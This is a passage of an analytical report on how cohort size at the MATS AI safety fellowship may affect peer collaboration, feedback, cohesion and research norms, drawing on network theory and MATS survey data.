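# Peer learning and community culture in large research cohorts

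## Research cohorts in AI safety and their growth past one hundred fellows

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues goals its makers never intended or because people misuse it. One way into the field is a research fellowship, a funded stay of a few months in which a newcomer carries out a research project under an experienced researcher, alongside other newcomers doing the same. The fellows a program admits for the same period form a cohort. Some fellowships cover a single subject, such as the one GovAI offers in AI governance (the rules and institutions that should guide the technology). GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes a three-month stay in which each fellow works on one governance project.

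MATS, based in Berkeley and London, takes in a wider range of work and has published figures for most of its recent cohorts. It began in late 2021. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the early rounds, and its call for the summer of 2022 named six mentors (SERI, 2022). MATS has since become an independent nonprofit. By the spring of 2025, it was offering participants, then called "scholars" and now called fellows, a shared office, seminars, support staff, housing, travel money and computing resources (MATS, 2025). The winter 2022–23 cohort had 58 participants, and 120 were planned for the summer of 2026. Alumni rate their peers and mentors as the most valuable part of the program, so it matters whether fellows still benefit as much from one another in a cohort twice as large.

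### How a fellowship at MATS works

Applicants to MATS first pick one or more tracks, which are broad fields of research. MATS had seven tracks for autumn 2026, including empirical work on AI models, theory, policy and governance, and biosecurity. Applicants then apply to streams within those tracks. A stream is the set of fellows who work on a common research agenda under one mentor or a joint group of mentors.

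Streams differ widely in size and habits. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 list expects to meet a single fellow for half an hour every Monday and Thursday. The "megastream" of summer 2026 was much larger. MATS said beforehand that dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations would pitch projects in an opening session. Fellows would try some of the projects for about a week, and each would then join one under the researcher who had pitched it. Fellows in the Alignment Research Center's stream work from the small nonprofit's own office.

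The mentor must give each fellow at least one hour per forty-hour working week. A research manager on MATS's staff also meets most fellows weekly, tracks their progress and helps when a project stalls. This main phase lasts ten to twelve weeks. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium.

Some fellows then go on to an extension phase, which offers six to twelve months of funded research with more independence and usually starts about two weeks after the main phase ends. In January 2026, MATS reported that about three quarters of fellows continue. According to MATS's job notice *Extension Program Manager*, recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows, who work in the London and Berkeley offices or remotely. A newcomer may therefore share a building with many extension fellows who aren't counted in the newcomer's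 own cohort. They are additional people to get to know, and they also know how the place works and could pass that on.

### The size of MATS cohorts

MATS grew in steps, starting from 58 fellows and 17 mentors in the winter of 2022–23. In their retrospective on the following winter's cohort, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues count 63 fellows and 20 mentors, hardly more than the year before. The first large jump came in the summer of 2024, for which an alumni profile on the program's website, *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, lists about 90 fellows and 40 mentors. MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows the following winter, although 87 prospective mentors had asked for a total of 223, so a shortage of willing mentors was evidently not what limited the cohort's size. In the summer of 2025, MATS supported 98 fellows with 57 mentors.

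The table follows the program through eight of its cohorts and keeps plans apart from figures that MATS gave afterwards.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Actual |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | Actual |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | Actual, rounded |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80 planned; about 80–90 afterwards | no official count given | Plan, then a rounded range covering this cohort and the one before |
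| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | Actual |
| Winter 2026 | no count given | no count given | None |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Planned |
| Autumn 2026 | no count given | no count given | None; the cohort runs from September 28 to December 4 |

The largest exact head count here is thus 98. The evidence that cohorts have passed one hundred is the plan for summer 2026 and two other documents consistent with it. MATS's *Program Talent Manager* (2026), a recruitment notice from February 2026, gives a figure of more than 100 fellows and more than 50 mentors per cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of admissions for summer 2026, reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications. The number enrolled may differ because some people decline and others come off the waiting list, but 126 offers are roughly consistent with a cohort of about 120.

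The table leaves winter 2026 blank because MATS put no head count on its page for that cohort, and its running totals are too unclear to support more than a guess. MATS counted 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026 and 631 alumni when it invited them for winter 2027, a difference of 185. If summer 2026 accounts for about 120 of those, some 65 remain for the winter, which is hard to reconcile with "100+" per cohort. But the totals may not be comparable, since at least one alumnus took part in two cohorts, and MATS may have included a running cohort in one total but not the other.

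MATS is also moving from two cohorts a year to three, and the autumn 2026 cohort is its first in that season. Fellows from several cohorts now overlap because extensions can last up to a year.

### Four things that fellows get from one another

"Community" covers at least four different things, and a larger cohort may affect them in different directions, so the word is too loose to test against cohort size.

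Collaboration is research that two or more fellows do together, during the program or after it. Most fellows at MATS have an independent project, and whether they work with others depends on the stream. In the megastream, fellows on the same project may meet daily without their mentor to go over what each has done and what comes next. The Alignment Research Center expects a typical fellow to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research.

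Informal feedback is what peers say about a fellow's research outside scheduled reviews and mentor meetings. MATS holds weekly lightning talks, which are very short presentations in a relaxed setting. A fellow might use one to show a surprising result, and at dinner someone from another stream might suggest a more ordinary explanation and a quick way to check it. Without that suggestion, the fellow could lose most of a week, because the next guaranteed hour with the mentor may be days away. Such exchanges are much harder to count than joint papers because they leave few records.

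Cohesion is the degree to which members know and trust one another and feel attached to one another and to the group. MATS fellows have many chances to build it in an ordinary week, through shared meals and housing, game nights, film nights and hikes. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the cohort of 58, went on to found Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and wrote in a testimonial for MATS that this "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the program let people see each other's work and progress without committing to anything. His account is useful because it describes a mechanism by which fellows can watch colleagues for weeks before choosing among them. It is weak evidence about cohort size, because Hobbhahn is one of the program's best-known successes, MATS prints his words to attract applicants,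 and he attended only one of the smaller cohorts.

Research norms are shared expectations about what counts as good research and how to treat colleagues' work. They guide fellows in decisions that no rule settles. For example, a fellow writing a research plan may find that a simple method works as well as the elaborate one the project was meant to develop, and must decide whether to present that finding as a result or hide it as an embarrassment. The fellow will probably look at what others in the office do, but their practices may differ. Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 fellows in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), tells applicants that he welcomes simple methods wherever they are the right tool. A stream on the theory of intelligent agents looks for philosophical and mathematical skill, and Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, greatly values fast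 execution.

Fellows also learn some standards through formal evaluation. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS alumni graded the research plans, with a median of 76 out of 100, and the presentations received crowdsourced scores with a median of 86. Grading by alumni lets earlier cohorts influence what the next one considers a good plan, though it is unclear from the medians whether the graders agreed.

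A cohort can do well on one of the four and badly on another. People who like each other a lot may hold back criticism, and fellows can exchange sharp, useful comments with colleagues they would never want to live with. Fellows could be highly satisfied with the program as a whole under almost any combination of results.

### What else changed while cohorts grew

MATS rebuilt much of the program between its cohort of 58 and its cohort of 120, so any differences between them may not be due to size.

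The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows, and the range of subjects widened. At least four governance mentors joined in the summer of 2024, and biosecurity and founding new organizations became tracks in the autumn of 2026. Two fellows picked at random from a recent cohort may have less to say about each other's work than two from an early one, regardless of cohort size.

MATS also centralized its admissions review for the summer 2026 cohort. Previously, each stream had reviewed its own applicants. In the new process, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum, then helped score the rest. For the empirical track, research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical execution for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. The streams then made the final rankings of the remaining applicants. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had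 chosen the empirical track and 17 had chosen policy and strategy (applicants could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap). If the new process selects people who are more or less inclined to help their peers, it will change the cohort's culture even if the cohort stays the same size.

The program's location and length have changed between cohorts. The winter 2022–23 cohort spent six weeks online and then two months together in Berkeley. Fellows in summer 2025 had a ten-week research phase, those in summer 2026 had twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, and the autumn 2026 program returns to ten. Two extra weeks give fellows much more time to get to know each other, but a second city makes that harder for those on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Pay has also changed, which may affect who applies. Vaughan and colleagues report a cut from $40 to $30 an hour before the winter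 of 2023–24, while the monthly stipend rises from $5,000 in autumn 2026 to $6,400 in winter 2027.

MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort was the first with a Scholar Support team, which coached fellows and helped them when they were stuck. MATS turned this support into research management a year later. By March 2026 it was hiring people to lead sub-teams of research managers, according to its *Senior Research Manager* (2026). It also employs community managers, whose duties include one-to-one meetings with fellows, emotional support, social events, and spotting problems early, according to its *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026).

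If fellows from summer 2026 had worked with fewer people outside their own stream than fellows from winter 2022–23, the reason might be that 120 people are too many to get to know. But fellows may also have needed each other less because there were more mentors, or had less in common because the subjects were more varied, and some of them were in London. Steady collaboration would be no easier to interpret. Size might be harmless, or it might do real damage that was offset by twelve weeks together and a team of community managers.

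Staffing raises a further difficulty, because MATS hired partly to cope with growth. "The effect of cohort size" can mean the effect of admitting more people while changing nothing else, or the combined effect of admitting more people and making the changes programs usually make in response, such as hiring managers and opening offices. Most theories of group size address the first. A director deciding whether to go from 100 fellows to 150 needs to know the second, along with the cost of the extra staff.

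Comparing large and small streams within a single cohort would remove some of these problems, since all the fellows would have the same stipend, calendar and community staff. Selection would still be a problem, because fellows choose which streams to apply to and mentors rank the applicants. Those who end up in a large joint stream therefore differ from those who work alone with one mentor even before the program starts. Avoiding this would require assigning fellows to groups at random or finding a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the groups almost at random.

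## What theory predicts when a cohort grows

A cohort of *n* fellows contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 30 fellows make 435 pairs, 60 make 1,770 and 120 make 7,140. Growing from 30 fellows to 120 therefore multiplies the number of possible relationships by about sixteen, but each fellow has no more time to form them.

Suppose each fellow gets to know ten others, whatever the size of the cohort. Network density, the share of all possible pairs who know each other, is then 10/(*n* − 1). It falls from 34 percent in a cohort of 30 to 17 percent in a cohort of 60 and 8 percent in a cohort of 120. To keep it at 34 percent in the largest cohort, each fellow would have to get to know 41 people in ten or twelve weeks. At 8 percent, two fellows picked at random are much less likely to know each other or to know somebody in common, though nobody is necessarily lonelier, since everyone still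 has ten acquaintances.

On the other hand, a larger cohort gives a fellow with a rare research interest a better chance of finding someone who shares it. Suppose that 2 percent of the people a program admits have that interest. In a cohort of *n*, the chance that at least one of the other *n* − 1 fellows shares it is 1 − 0.98^(*n* − 1), which is 44 percent in a cohort of 30, 70 percent in a cohort of 60 and 91 percent in a cohort of 120. The formula assumes that the program keeps drawing on the same mix of people. If it grows by adding new fields, as MATS has done, the share with that interest may fall below 2 percent, which would remove much of the gain.

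Dividing the cohort into streams gives each fellow a manageable number of peers to get to know, but the streams contain only a small share of the possible relationships. Each stream of ten fellows contains 45 pairs, so twelve streams contain 540. Even if everyone got to know their whole stream, those pairs would make up under 8 percent of the 7,140 in a cohort of 120. In a cohort of 30, three streams of ten would cover 31 percent of the pairs.

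### More choice and more similar friends

A fellow in a larger cohort has more people to choose from, and may use that choice to find people of the same background or field. Sociologists call the tendency to befriend similar people homophily. *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007) separates two sources of it. People may prefer friends of their own type, and they may also meet their own type more often than chance would suggest, for instance through clubs or existing friends.

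Some of the pattern would appear without either source. The economists credit the sociologist Peter Blau with pointing out in 1977 that every friendship between two groups includes one member of each, so members of the smaller group must have more such friendships per head. In a cohort with 90 fellows in empirical research and 30 in governance, if the governance fellows average three empirical friends each, the empirical fellows average only one governance friend each, so they would look cliquish in a survey even if they had never turned anybody away.

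Currarini and colleagues therefore use an index that adjusts for a group's share of the population. If *w* is that share and *H* is the proportion of members' friendships that stay inside the group, the index is (*H* − *w*)/(1 − *w*). It is zero when friendships follow the population's proportions and one when members befriend only each other. A group with 96 percent of its friendships inside scores 0.2 if it makes up 95 percent of the population, and 0.96 if it makes up 5 percent.

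In their model, people spend a fixed amount of time meeting each potential friend and stop when another friend would no longer be worth the time. The economists fitted the model to friendships within and between racial groups in 84 American high schools. In the best fit, a friend of another race was worth 80 percent as much as a friend of the same race, and people also met others of their own race disproportionately often. Biased preferences could explain why members of small minorities had about six friends each, while members of large majorities had more than eight. But explaining why most groups favored their own members also requires biased meetings, because without them, a surplus of friendships within one group forces a shortfall within another.

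The model uses each group's share of the population, not head counts, so it predicts the same homophily when a cohort doubles and keeps the same mix of fields. The common idea that more choice leads to more sorting therefore needs another assumption, plausibly that some activities require a minimum number of people. A field that attracts 5 percent of fellows has one or two of them in a cohort of 30 and six in a cohort of 120, which is enough to run their own reading group. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009), in *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, suggest a similar explanation for why small racial groups kept more to themselves in larger schools, though they claim only an association.

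The mix of fields may matter more than the number of fellows. In the high schools, homophily was weakest for very small and very large groups and strongest for those in between. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) derives a similar pattern from another model, in which homophily peaks when groups are equal in size. If a mostly empirical program built up sizable governance and biosecurity tracks, its fellows might therefore sort more by field even if the cohort didn't grow.

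More sorting could help some outcomes and hurt others. Currarini and colleagues note that in professional networks, people of the same type communicate more easily but benefit less from each other creatively. More sorting could therefore make joint projects easier to start, but leave fellows less likely to have dinner with an outsider who sees an ordinary explanation for a surprising result.

### Reasons to help and to correct

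Suppose a speaker at a cohort-wide talk makes a mistake that would mislead everyone present. Any listener could correct it, and everyone would benefit, but speaking up is awkward, so each would rather someone else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and their model predicts how the size of the group affects the outcome.

Suppose the correction is worth *b* to each of *n* listeners, and whoever speaks loses *c* by doing so. If all listeners follow the same strategy, each must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, since otherwise all of them would speak or none would. So *c* must equal *b* times the chance that the other *n* − 1 all stay silent. The chance that nobody speaks is then (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

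If the burden of speaking up is a fifth as large as the benefit of the correction, the chance that any given listener speaks up falls from 5.4 percent in an audience of 30 to 1.3 percent in an audience of 120. The chance that nobody speaks up rises only from 19 percent to 20 percent, because most of the increase happens in much smaller groups: it is 4 percent for two people and 17 percent for ten. So if people in big groups leave things to others, we should expect each fellow to do less, but we have little reason to expect more mistakes to go uncorrected at 120 than at 30.

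This result holds only where one volunteer is enough and everyone can spot the mistake. On average, about 1.6 people would speak up in either audience, which is enough for one correction but far too few for work that grows with the cohort, such as reading everyone's drafts. The result also changes for mistakes that only a specialist would notice, because a larger audience is more likely to include that specialist.

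The sociologist Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, describes how a group can get around the problem with a norm of acting in the group's interest, which members reward with status and approval. He also explains that people do favors for individuals because a favor gives the helper something like a "credit slip" for a favor in return, which is worth having only if the other person can be trusted to return the favor.

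Both depend on what Coleman calls closure, which exists when the people someone deals with also deal with each other. If A treats B and C badly, they can warn each other and act together to stop it only if they know each other. Coleman's example is the New York wholesale diamond market, where merchants hand each other bags of stones to examine in private without formal insurance, and anyone who cheated would lose ties to family, friends and congregation. Fellows have much less at stake in a stay of ten or twelve weeks, although in a small field they may need one another later as referees, colleagues or co-founders.

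If fellows know the same number of people however large the cohort is, closure weakens as the cohort grows. Suppose every fellow knows ten others. Those ten form 45 pairs who have that fellow in common, so a cohort of *n* fellows has 45*n* shared acquaintances across *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, an average of 90/(*n* − 1) per pair. That is 3.1 in a cohort of 30 and 0.8 in a cohort of 120. In the larger cohort, a fellow who takes feedback from everyone and never gives any is more likely to find new people who haven't heard about it.

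Streams can restore closure locally. Suppose each fellow knows the nine others in a stream of ten, plus one person from another stream. Two members of the same stream then share eight acquaintances, however large the cohort is. Two fellows from different streams share an average of 0.9 acquaintances in a cohort of 30, but only 0.16 in a cohort of 120. On Coleman's argument, growth should therefore leave trust and reciprocity largely intact within streams but weaken them between streams. Coleman also warns that effective norms can suppress useful departures from them as well as harmful ones, so a very close stream might be a bad place to try an odd idea.

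### Knowing who knows what, and the value of bridges

The 91 percent figure is the chance that a rare match is somewhere in the cohort, not the chance that a fellow will find that person. A fellow who gets to know ten people at random has an 18 percent chance of a match among them, whether the cohort has 30 members or 120.

To do better, fellows must know who knows what. Psychologists call this knowledge transactive memory when a group shares it. Members of a small team learn it by working together, but nobody can learn it that way about 119 people in ten weeks. Coleman points out that acquiring information takes attention, which is always scarce, so people often rely on relationships they keep up for other reasons. For example, a social scientist can follow neighboring fields by chatting to colleagues, if most of them keep up with their own.

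A fellow can ask acquaintances whether they know anyone suitable. In the example with nine streammates and one outsider, that question covers at most 28 people: the ten acquaintances, the outsider's nine streammates, and the nine outsiders whom the fellow's own streammates know. If the interest is equally common in every stream, the chance that at least one of the 28 shares it is 43 percent, almost the same as the chance of a match anywhere in a cohort of 30. Word of mouth does not reach the other 90 people, but a directory of interests or a well-informed research manager could help the fellow find a match among them. If the ten acquaintances were instead scattered at random over the cohort, the same question would cover about 68 people and raise the chance to roughly 75 percent.

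The sociologist Granovetter gave the general form of this argument in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). The stronger the tie between two people, the more their circles of friends overlap. When close friends pass on a rumor, many of them hear it a second and third time, and it tends to die out within a few cliques. Casual acquaintances are more likely to carry it from one clique to another. Granovetter adds in a footnote that if nobody ever tired of retelling the rumor, everyone would eventually hear it, so weak ties mainly affect how fast it spreads. Speed matters in a fellowship because a useful trick that takes eleven weeks to cross the building may arrive after the fellows who could have used it have left.

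Ties between any two streams become scarcer, on average, as the number of streams grows. If each stream has ten fellows and each fellow has one acquaintance outside the stream, a cohort of 30 has 15 such ties across three pairs of streams, an average of five per pair. A cohort of 120 has 60 ties across 66 pairs, so at least six pairs have no direct tie, even though each fellow has as many outside acquaintances as before.

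Bridges may also benefit the people who form them. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, observes that opinions vary less within groups than between them, so people with contacts in several groups know of more alternatives. Among managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company, he found that those whose contacts spanned otherwise separate groups had more than their share of good ideas, promotions and favorable evaluations. Causation may run partly the other way, since able managers probably attract wider contacts. Other people don't necessarily benefit either. Kwon et al. (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, note that researchers have described such go-betweens as serving either their own goals or those of the group. The only fellow who knows both the governance stream and the interpretability stream might introduce people to each other, or might just use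 ideas from each stream in their own work.

The weak-ties argument originally rested on thin evidence. Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, observes that Granovetter's paper is almost entirely qualitative, with no formulas and few statistics. Granovetter acknowledged that earlier studies of how ideas spread could not settle the matter, because their surveys sharply limited how many contacts a person could name and so tended to leave out weak ties.

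### Dunbar's number

Some readers will expect a limit of about 150 people, known as Dunbar's number after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. He fitted a line to primate data relating the size of a species' groups to the relative size of its neocortex (the outer part of the brain), then extended it to humans. Supporters also cite villages, military units and Christmas card lists of roughly that size, and the Swedish Tax Authority reorganized its offices to stay below the limit.

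Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, re-estimated human group size with newer data and several statistical methods. One set of methods gave averages of 69 to 109, and another gave 16 to 42. The model they consider the best test gave 69, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 292. These figures are averages, whereas the popular figure is a maximum. They also cite the objection that people use culture and institutions to overcome any limits their brains impose. A cohort of 120 is below the popular figure but well above the new central estimate, so a director can learn nothing useful from either. Lack of time is much more likely than brain size to limit fellows' relationships.

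### Where the theories disagree

The arguments predict different patterns of decline as a cohort grows. Density falls smoothly, with no threshold. Under the volunteer's dilemma, nearly all the harm occurs before the cohort reaches 30 people, and almost none occurs between 30 and 120. A cognitive limit would produce a fairly sudden drop. Records from cohorts of 60, 90 and 120 could help distinguish these patterns, if the programs had asked the same questions each time and little else had changed.

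Models also differ on how many people each fellow will know. In the basic model of Currarini and colleagues, that number stays the same as a cohort grows, provided the mix of people doesn't change. But they also consider increasing returns, where people in larger groups meet potential friends faster. If a busy office with 120 fellows works like that, ten acquaintances is too low for the larger cohort, and density falls less than calculated.

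The predictions differ more sharply for collaboration between streams. The arithmetic of rare matches implies more of it in a larger cohort, because a fellow's best partner is more likely to be in the cohort and to belong to another stream. Coleman's argument implies less, because fellows from different streams have fewer acquaintances in common and so less reason to trust each other. A program could investigate what limits collaboration by arranging introductions. These should lead to new projects if fellows simply had trouble finding each other, but if fellows lacked trust or preferred people from their own field, they would probably talk happily and write few papers together.

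Theories of closure and of bridges conflict most when a program decides how to divide a cohort. Coleman's reasoning favors small groups that stay together, since members who keep meeting can build reputations and hold one another to promises. Granovetter's and Burt's favors moving people between groups, since stable groups pass news along slowly and come to think alike. If a program reshuffled its groups every three weeks, Burt would therefore expect better ideas, though Coleman would expect members to do fewer favors for one another. Stable groups could also each develop their own idea of good research, while frequent mixing could produce a single idea across the cohort, a possibility that experiments on conventions can examine.

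## What participants report about learning from peers

We can't tell from theory whether fellows in a larger cohort get to know more people or the same number, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. MATS asked two consecutive cohorts, in summer 2023 and the following winter, nearly identical questions about contacts and collaborators. It also surveyed alumni of its first four programs and fellows in one extension phase. The answers are decent evidence of what fellows value in their peers, but poor evidence about cohort size because the two cohorts were almost the same size, with 60 and 63 fellows.

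### How fellows rank mentors and peers

In the summer of 2023, MATS asked fellows how much of the program's value came from their mentor. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who wrote up the results for MATS, report that 61 percent credited the mentor with at least half. The other 39 percent must have found most of the value elsewhere, but they weren't necessarily unhappy with their mentors, since fellows rated mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average. One fellow who put the mentor's share at only 20 percent said the mentor made introductions, listened, and arranged an outside review of the team's paper. Rocket and colleagues attribute the low shares to how much some fellows valued the cohort and the wider research community in Berkeley. They don't separate the two, so it is unclear how much of the remaining value came from peers.

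A share is also an awkward measure because it falls whenever another source of learning improves. A fellow who thought highly of both their mentor and their officemates might answer 50 percent, and so might a fellow who thought little of either.

Fellows' backgrounds seem to matter too. Among fellows who rated their mentors equally highly, those who would otherwise have spent the summer at an alignment organization gave the mentor a larger share of the credit. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows already had some connections in the field, so they gained less from meeting peers and other researchers. If so, a program that starts admitting more experienced people could see its ratings of peers fall, whatever the size of the cohort. But the pattern comes from at most 60 people and is one of several that Rocket and colleagues report together, so it may be a coincidence.

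For the winter of 2023–24, MATS changed the question and asked fellows to rate each element of the program on a scale from little or no value, through a small or significant portion of the value, to "most valuable part of MATS". In its retrospective, MATS reports that 38 percent rated mentorship the most valuable part, and that 50 percent of the others chose the cohort of peers. The figure for mentorship had been 61 percent in the summer, but the lower winter figure doesn't necessarily mean that mentors mattered less, because a mentor can supply half the program's value without being its most valuable part.

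The 50 percent can be read in two ways, because 15 of the 61 fellows who answered didn't choose any element as the most valuable. If 23 fellows (38 percent) chose mentorship, 38 did not. Half of those 38 is 19, so peers would be the top choice of 31 percent of everyone who answered, and only four fellows would have chosen anything else. If MATS instead excluded the 15 fellows before taking half, 23 would remain, and peers would be the top choice of 11 or 12 people, a little under 20 percent of everyone who answered. The first reading fits better because half of 23 isn't a whole number. On that reading, peers came fairly close behind mentors, assuming nobody put two elements at the top.

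In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni who had taken part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 replied. Of these, 82 percent called their peers either the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship.

The two results are compatible because one counts only first places and the other counts everyone who benefited substantially. Mentors varied a lot, and those who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. Fellows can't easily replace a mentor who is too busy, but they can talk to dozens of other peers if one doesn't help them. A good mentor would then be the best part of the program for many fellows, and peers would be at least a substantial part for nearly all. Memory could also affect what alumni report, since some still work with people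 they met in the program long after their mentor's formal duties ended.

### What peers did for one another

A fellow in the summer of 2023 wrote that "the scholars spent all day talking to each other about their research". Peers would predict that an approach would fail, recommend reading, or say that an idea seemed unlikely to have much impact. The fellow estimated that this informal feedback improved research iteration "perhaps by a factor of 3".

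The number is one person's impression, since nobody timed anything, but the mechanism is believable. In the following winter, the median fellow reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, which is 5 percent of a forty-hour week. Peers were around for much of the rest. The comment accompanied a question about how much MATS had improved fellows' ability to steer their own research, and the average answer was 6.9 out of 10. That rating covers mentors, coaching and everything else in the program, so it isn't enough to confirm that peers made the difference.

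Some fellows used their peers as substitute mentors. One fellow in the winter cohort had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level. The fellow still got enough guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations with the rest of the cohort. Another fellow worked remotely and, in the last two or three weeks, met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes. This fellow did the project mostly alone, "with the help of others". A larger cohort might make such help easier to find, but the peers who helped these two fellows may well have been close colleagues they would have met in a cohort of any size.

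Informal feedback can also continue after a fellowship. One respondent in MATS's alumni survey said researchers they met through the program had since asked them for comments on drafts and discussed future research with them. Another valued the "sense of community" because it had helped them refine their ideas.

Fellows weren't always sure how frank to be. One of the 63 fellows in the winter cohort asked MATS's community manager whether to be "more positive vs realistic" when discussing other fellows' projects. The fellow may have been unable to tell what the norm was from colleagues' behavior, or may have known the norm and disliked it. MATS published the remark among examples of how the community manager had helped, but didn't include the answer.

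Alumni had trouble saying where they had picked up their general understanding of the field. One called it "an osmosis process" that was hard to credit to specific people, and listed seminars, peers, other people's mentors and parties. A survey in which participants rate the value of each program element will probably measure this kind of learning badly, because two people who learned the same things in the same way could credit different elements, such as peers or networking events.

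At the symposium that closed MATS's winter program, talks received an average of 15 formal evaluations each, and none received fewer than four. Fellows, alumni, staff and outside researchers all took part. But the surveys didn't measure how often fellows commented informally on each other's work.

Even cohorts of this size were not fully cohesive. Some fellows in summer 2023 wanted more socializing, so MATS planned more social events for the first weeks of the next program. In the alumni survey, one person described MATS as extraordinarily positive in every respect "except socially". Another left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, though they held MATS only partly responsible. A director who heard similar complaints in a cohort of 120 would have to show that the complaints had become more common before blaming growth.

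### Counting contacts and collaborators

To find out how many useful relationships fellows formed, MATS asked them for two numbers at the start and end of the research phase and calculated the change in each. In the summer of 2023, the first was the number of professionals in the field whom they "would feel comfortable reaching out to for professional advice or support". MATS suggested counting the people they could contact for 30 minutes of career advice. The second was the number of people they could approach about collaborating on a research project. MATS told them to imagine a project idea and count the people they knew who could plausibly work on it with them.

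The median fellow gained 4.5 professional contacts, with a standard deviation of 6.2 across the cohort. One fellow's count fell from 30 to 20, which Rocket and colleagues attributed to inconsistent guessing, since fellows couldn't see their earlier answers. Another went from 0 to 999 on both questions, explaining that they had first felt unable to message anyone and now felt able to message anyone. Rocket and colleagues left this fellow out of their charts. In a cohort of 60, that answer would have raised the average gain by more than 16.

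The fellow who answered 999 had read the question correctly, because someone who becomes less shy can approach more people without having met any of them. The question therefore measured confidence as well as acquaintance. For the winter, MATS made the wording a little stricter, asking about professionals whom fellows "know and feel comfortable reaching out to". It also specified people they knew in the main question about collaborators.

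MATS has published three figures that don't quite agree for how many potential collaborators participants gained in summer 2023. The retrospective's summary gives an average of 5, its body gives an average of 6.0, and the later alumni report gives a median of 6. The mean could have been 5 and the median 6, with the median mislabeled as an "average" in the body. The discrepancy is larger than the difference of half a contact between the two cohorts' medians on the other question.

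In the winter, fellows gained a median of 5 professional contacts and 5 potential collaborators. MATS also asked fellows at the start and end of the program what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety. A lack of collaborators was among the obstacles that shrank most.

These contacts needn't be peers. MATS reminded fellows in both cohorts that the questions weren't just about people they had met in the program. Someone who met five researchers at a party in Berkeley and hardly spoke to the other fellows would report the same gain as someone who spent ten weeks exchanging ideas with five officemates. A fellow might also know 30 colleagues well enough to have lunch with them but feel able to propose a project to only three. So the figure of five doesn't estimate how many members of the cohort a fellow gets to know, and it can't replace the ten acquaintances assumed in the network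 density calculations.

Potential collaborators may never work together, so the alumni survey is somewhat better evidence of actual research relationships. In that survey, 63 percent of respondents said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, 54 percent said they had met a mentor or adviser, and 15 percent reported none of the kinds of connection that MATS asked about. Some of the collaborators may have been from outside the cohort, because the question also covered people fellows met at networking events.

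The 72 respondents were only 46 percent of the alumni, and those who had found collaborators may have been more likely to reply. Assuming all 72 answered the question, the true share of alumni who had met a collaborator would be about 29 percent if none of those who did not reply had met one, and about 83 percent if all of them had. The true figure is probably much nearer the middle, but the range is wide enough to hide a large difference between cohorts. Of the respondents, 46 percent said that more connections to collaborators would still help them.

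### After the cohort disperses

After working together in one place, 36 fellows from the winter cohort continued their research in different locations during an extension phase from April to July 2024. About 16 worked in London, four in Berkeley and 16 remotely. MATS's retrospective on this phase draws on a survey of 16 people near the end, most of them in London, and on a survey and interviews with 18 people about five months later.

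Fellows appreciated having more time and fewer obligations, but some felt more isolated or missed the collaborative energy of the main program. They advised future fellows to look for collaborators early, make time for the community, and approach people in the office even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them". They also warned against withdrawing from others in the hope of getting more done.

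Small groups aren't automatically closer. The group of 36 was no closer than the original 63, even though its members had already spent ten weeks together. But the fellows were now in different places, their mentors were less involved, and the program had fewer events. Any of these could have outweighed the advantages of a smaller group, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It does suggest that a smaller group helps little when fellows rarely see each other.

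Unlike some fellows, Sara Price found it easier to collaborate with people from other streams during the extension, because its structure was looser. This was partly why she thought the extension might be the most valuable part of MATS. Her experience supports the idea that streams can keep people apart as well as bring them together. In the main phase, fellows have only ten weeks to start a project and satisfy a mentor, so they may have to put off interesting conversations with people in other streams. The program's structure was apparently the obstacle for Price, so introducing her to more people during the main phase might not have helped much.

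MATS staff also report that some new fellows set out to extend an earlier fellow's research without knowing about or being in touch with that person. The staff believe an early introduction could have saved the new fellows several weeks, a large part of any fellowship. They think such introductions are feasible when the same research manager oversees both projects, but difficult across entire cohorts.

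This is a rare documented case of a problem that theories of transactive memory predict, in which the right person exists but nobody makes the connection. It also shows that a program must keep track of more people than its current cohort. Even if it never admits more than 60 people at a time, every season adds past projects that somebody ought to remember.

### A research cohort of about ten

Participants in a much smaller program also valued their peers, but many didn't stay close to them. *From Classroom to Community* (Fakhoury and Peterson, 2024) studied the Emerging Scholars Program at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which matches about ten undergraduates a year with faculty research projects in the arts, humanities and social sciences. Students work about nine hours a week and meet their mentor weekly. The cohort meets monthly to share progress, help with each other's problems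 and practice skills such as public speaking.

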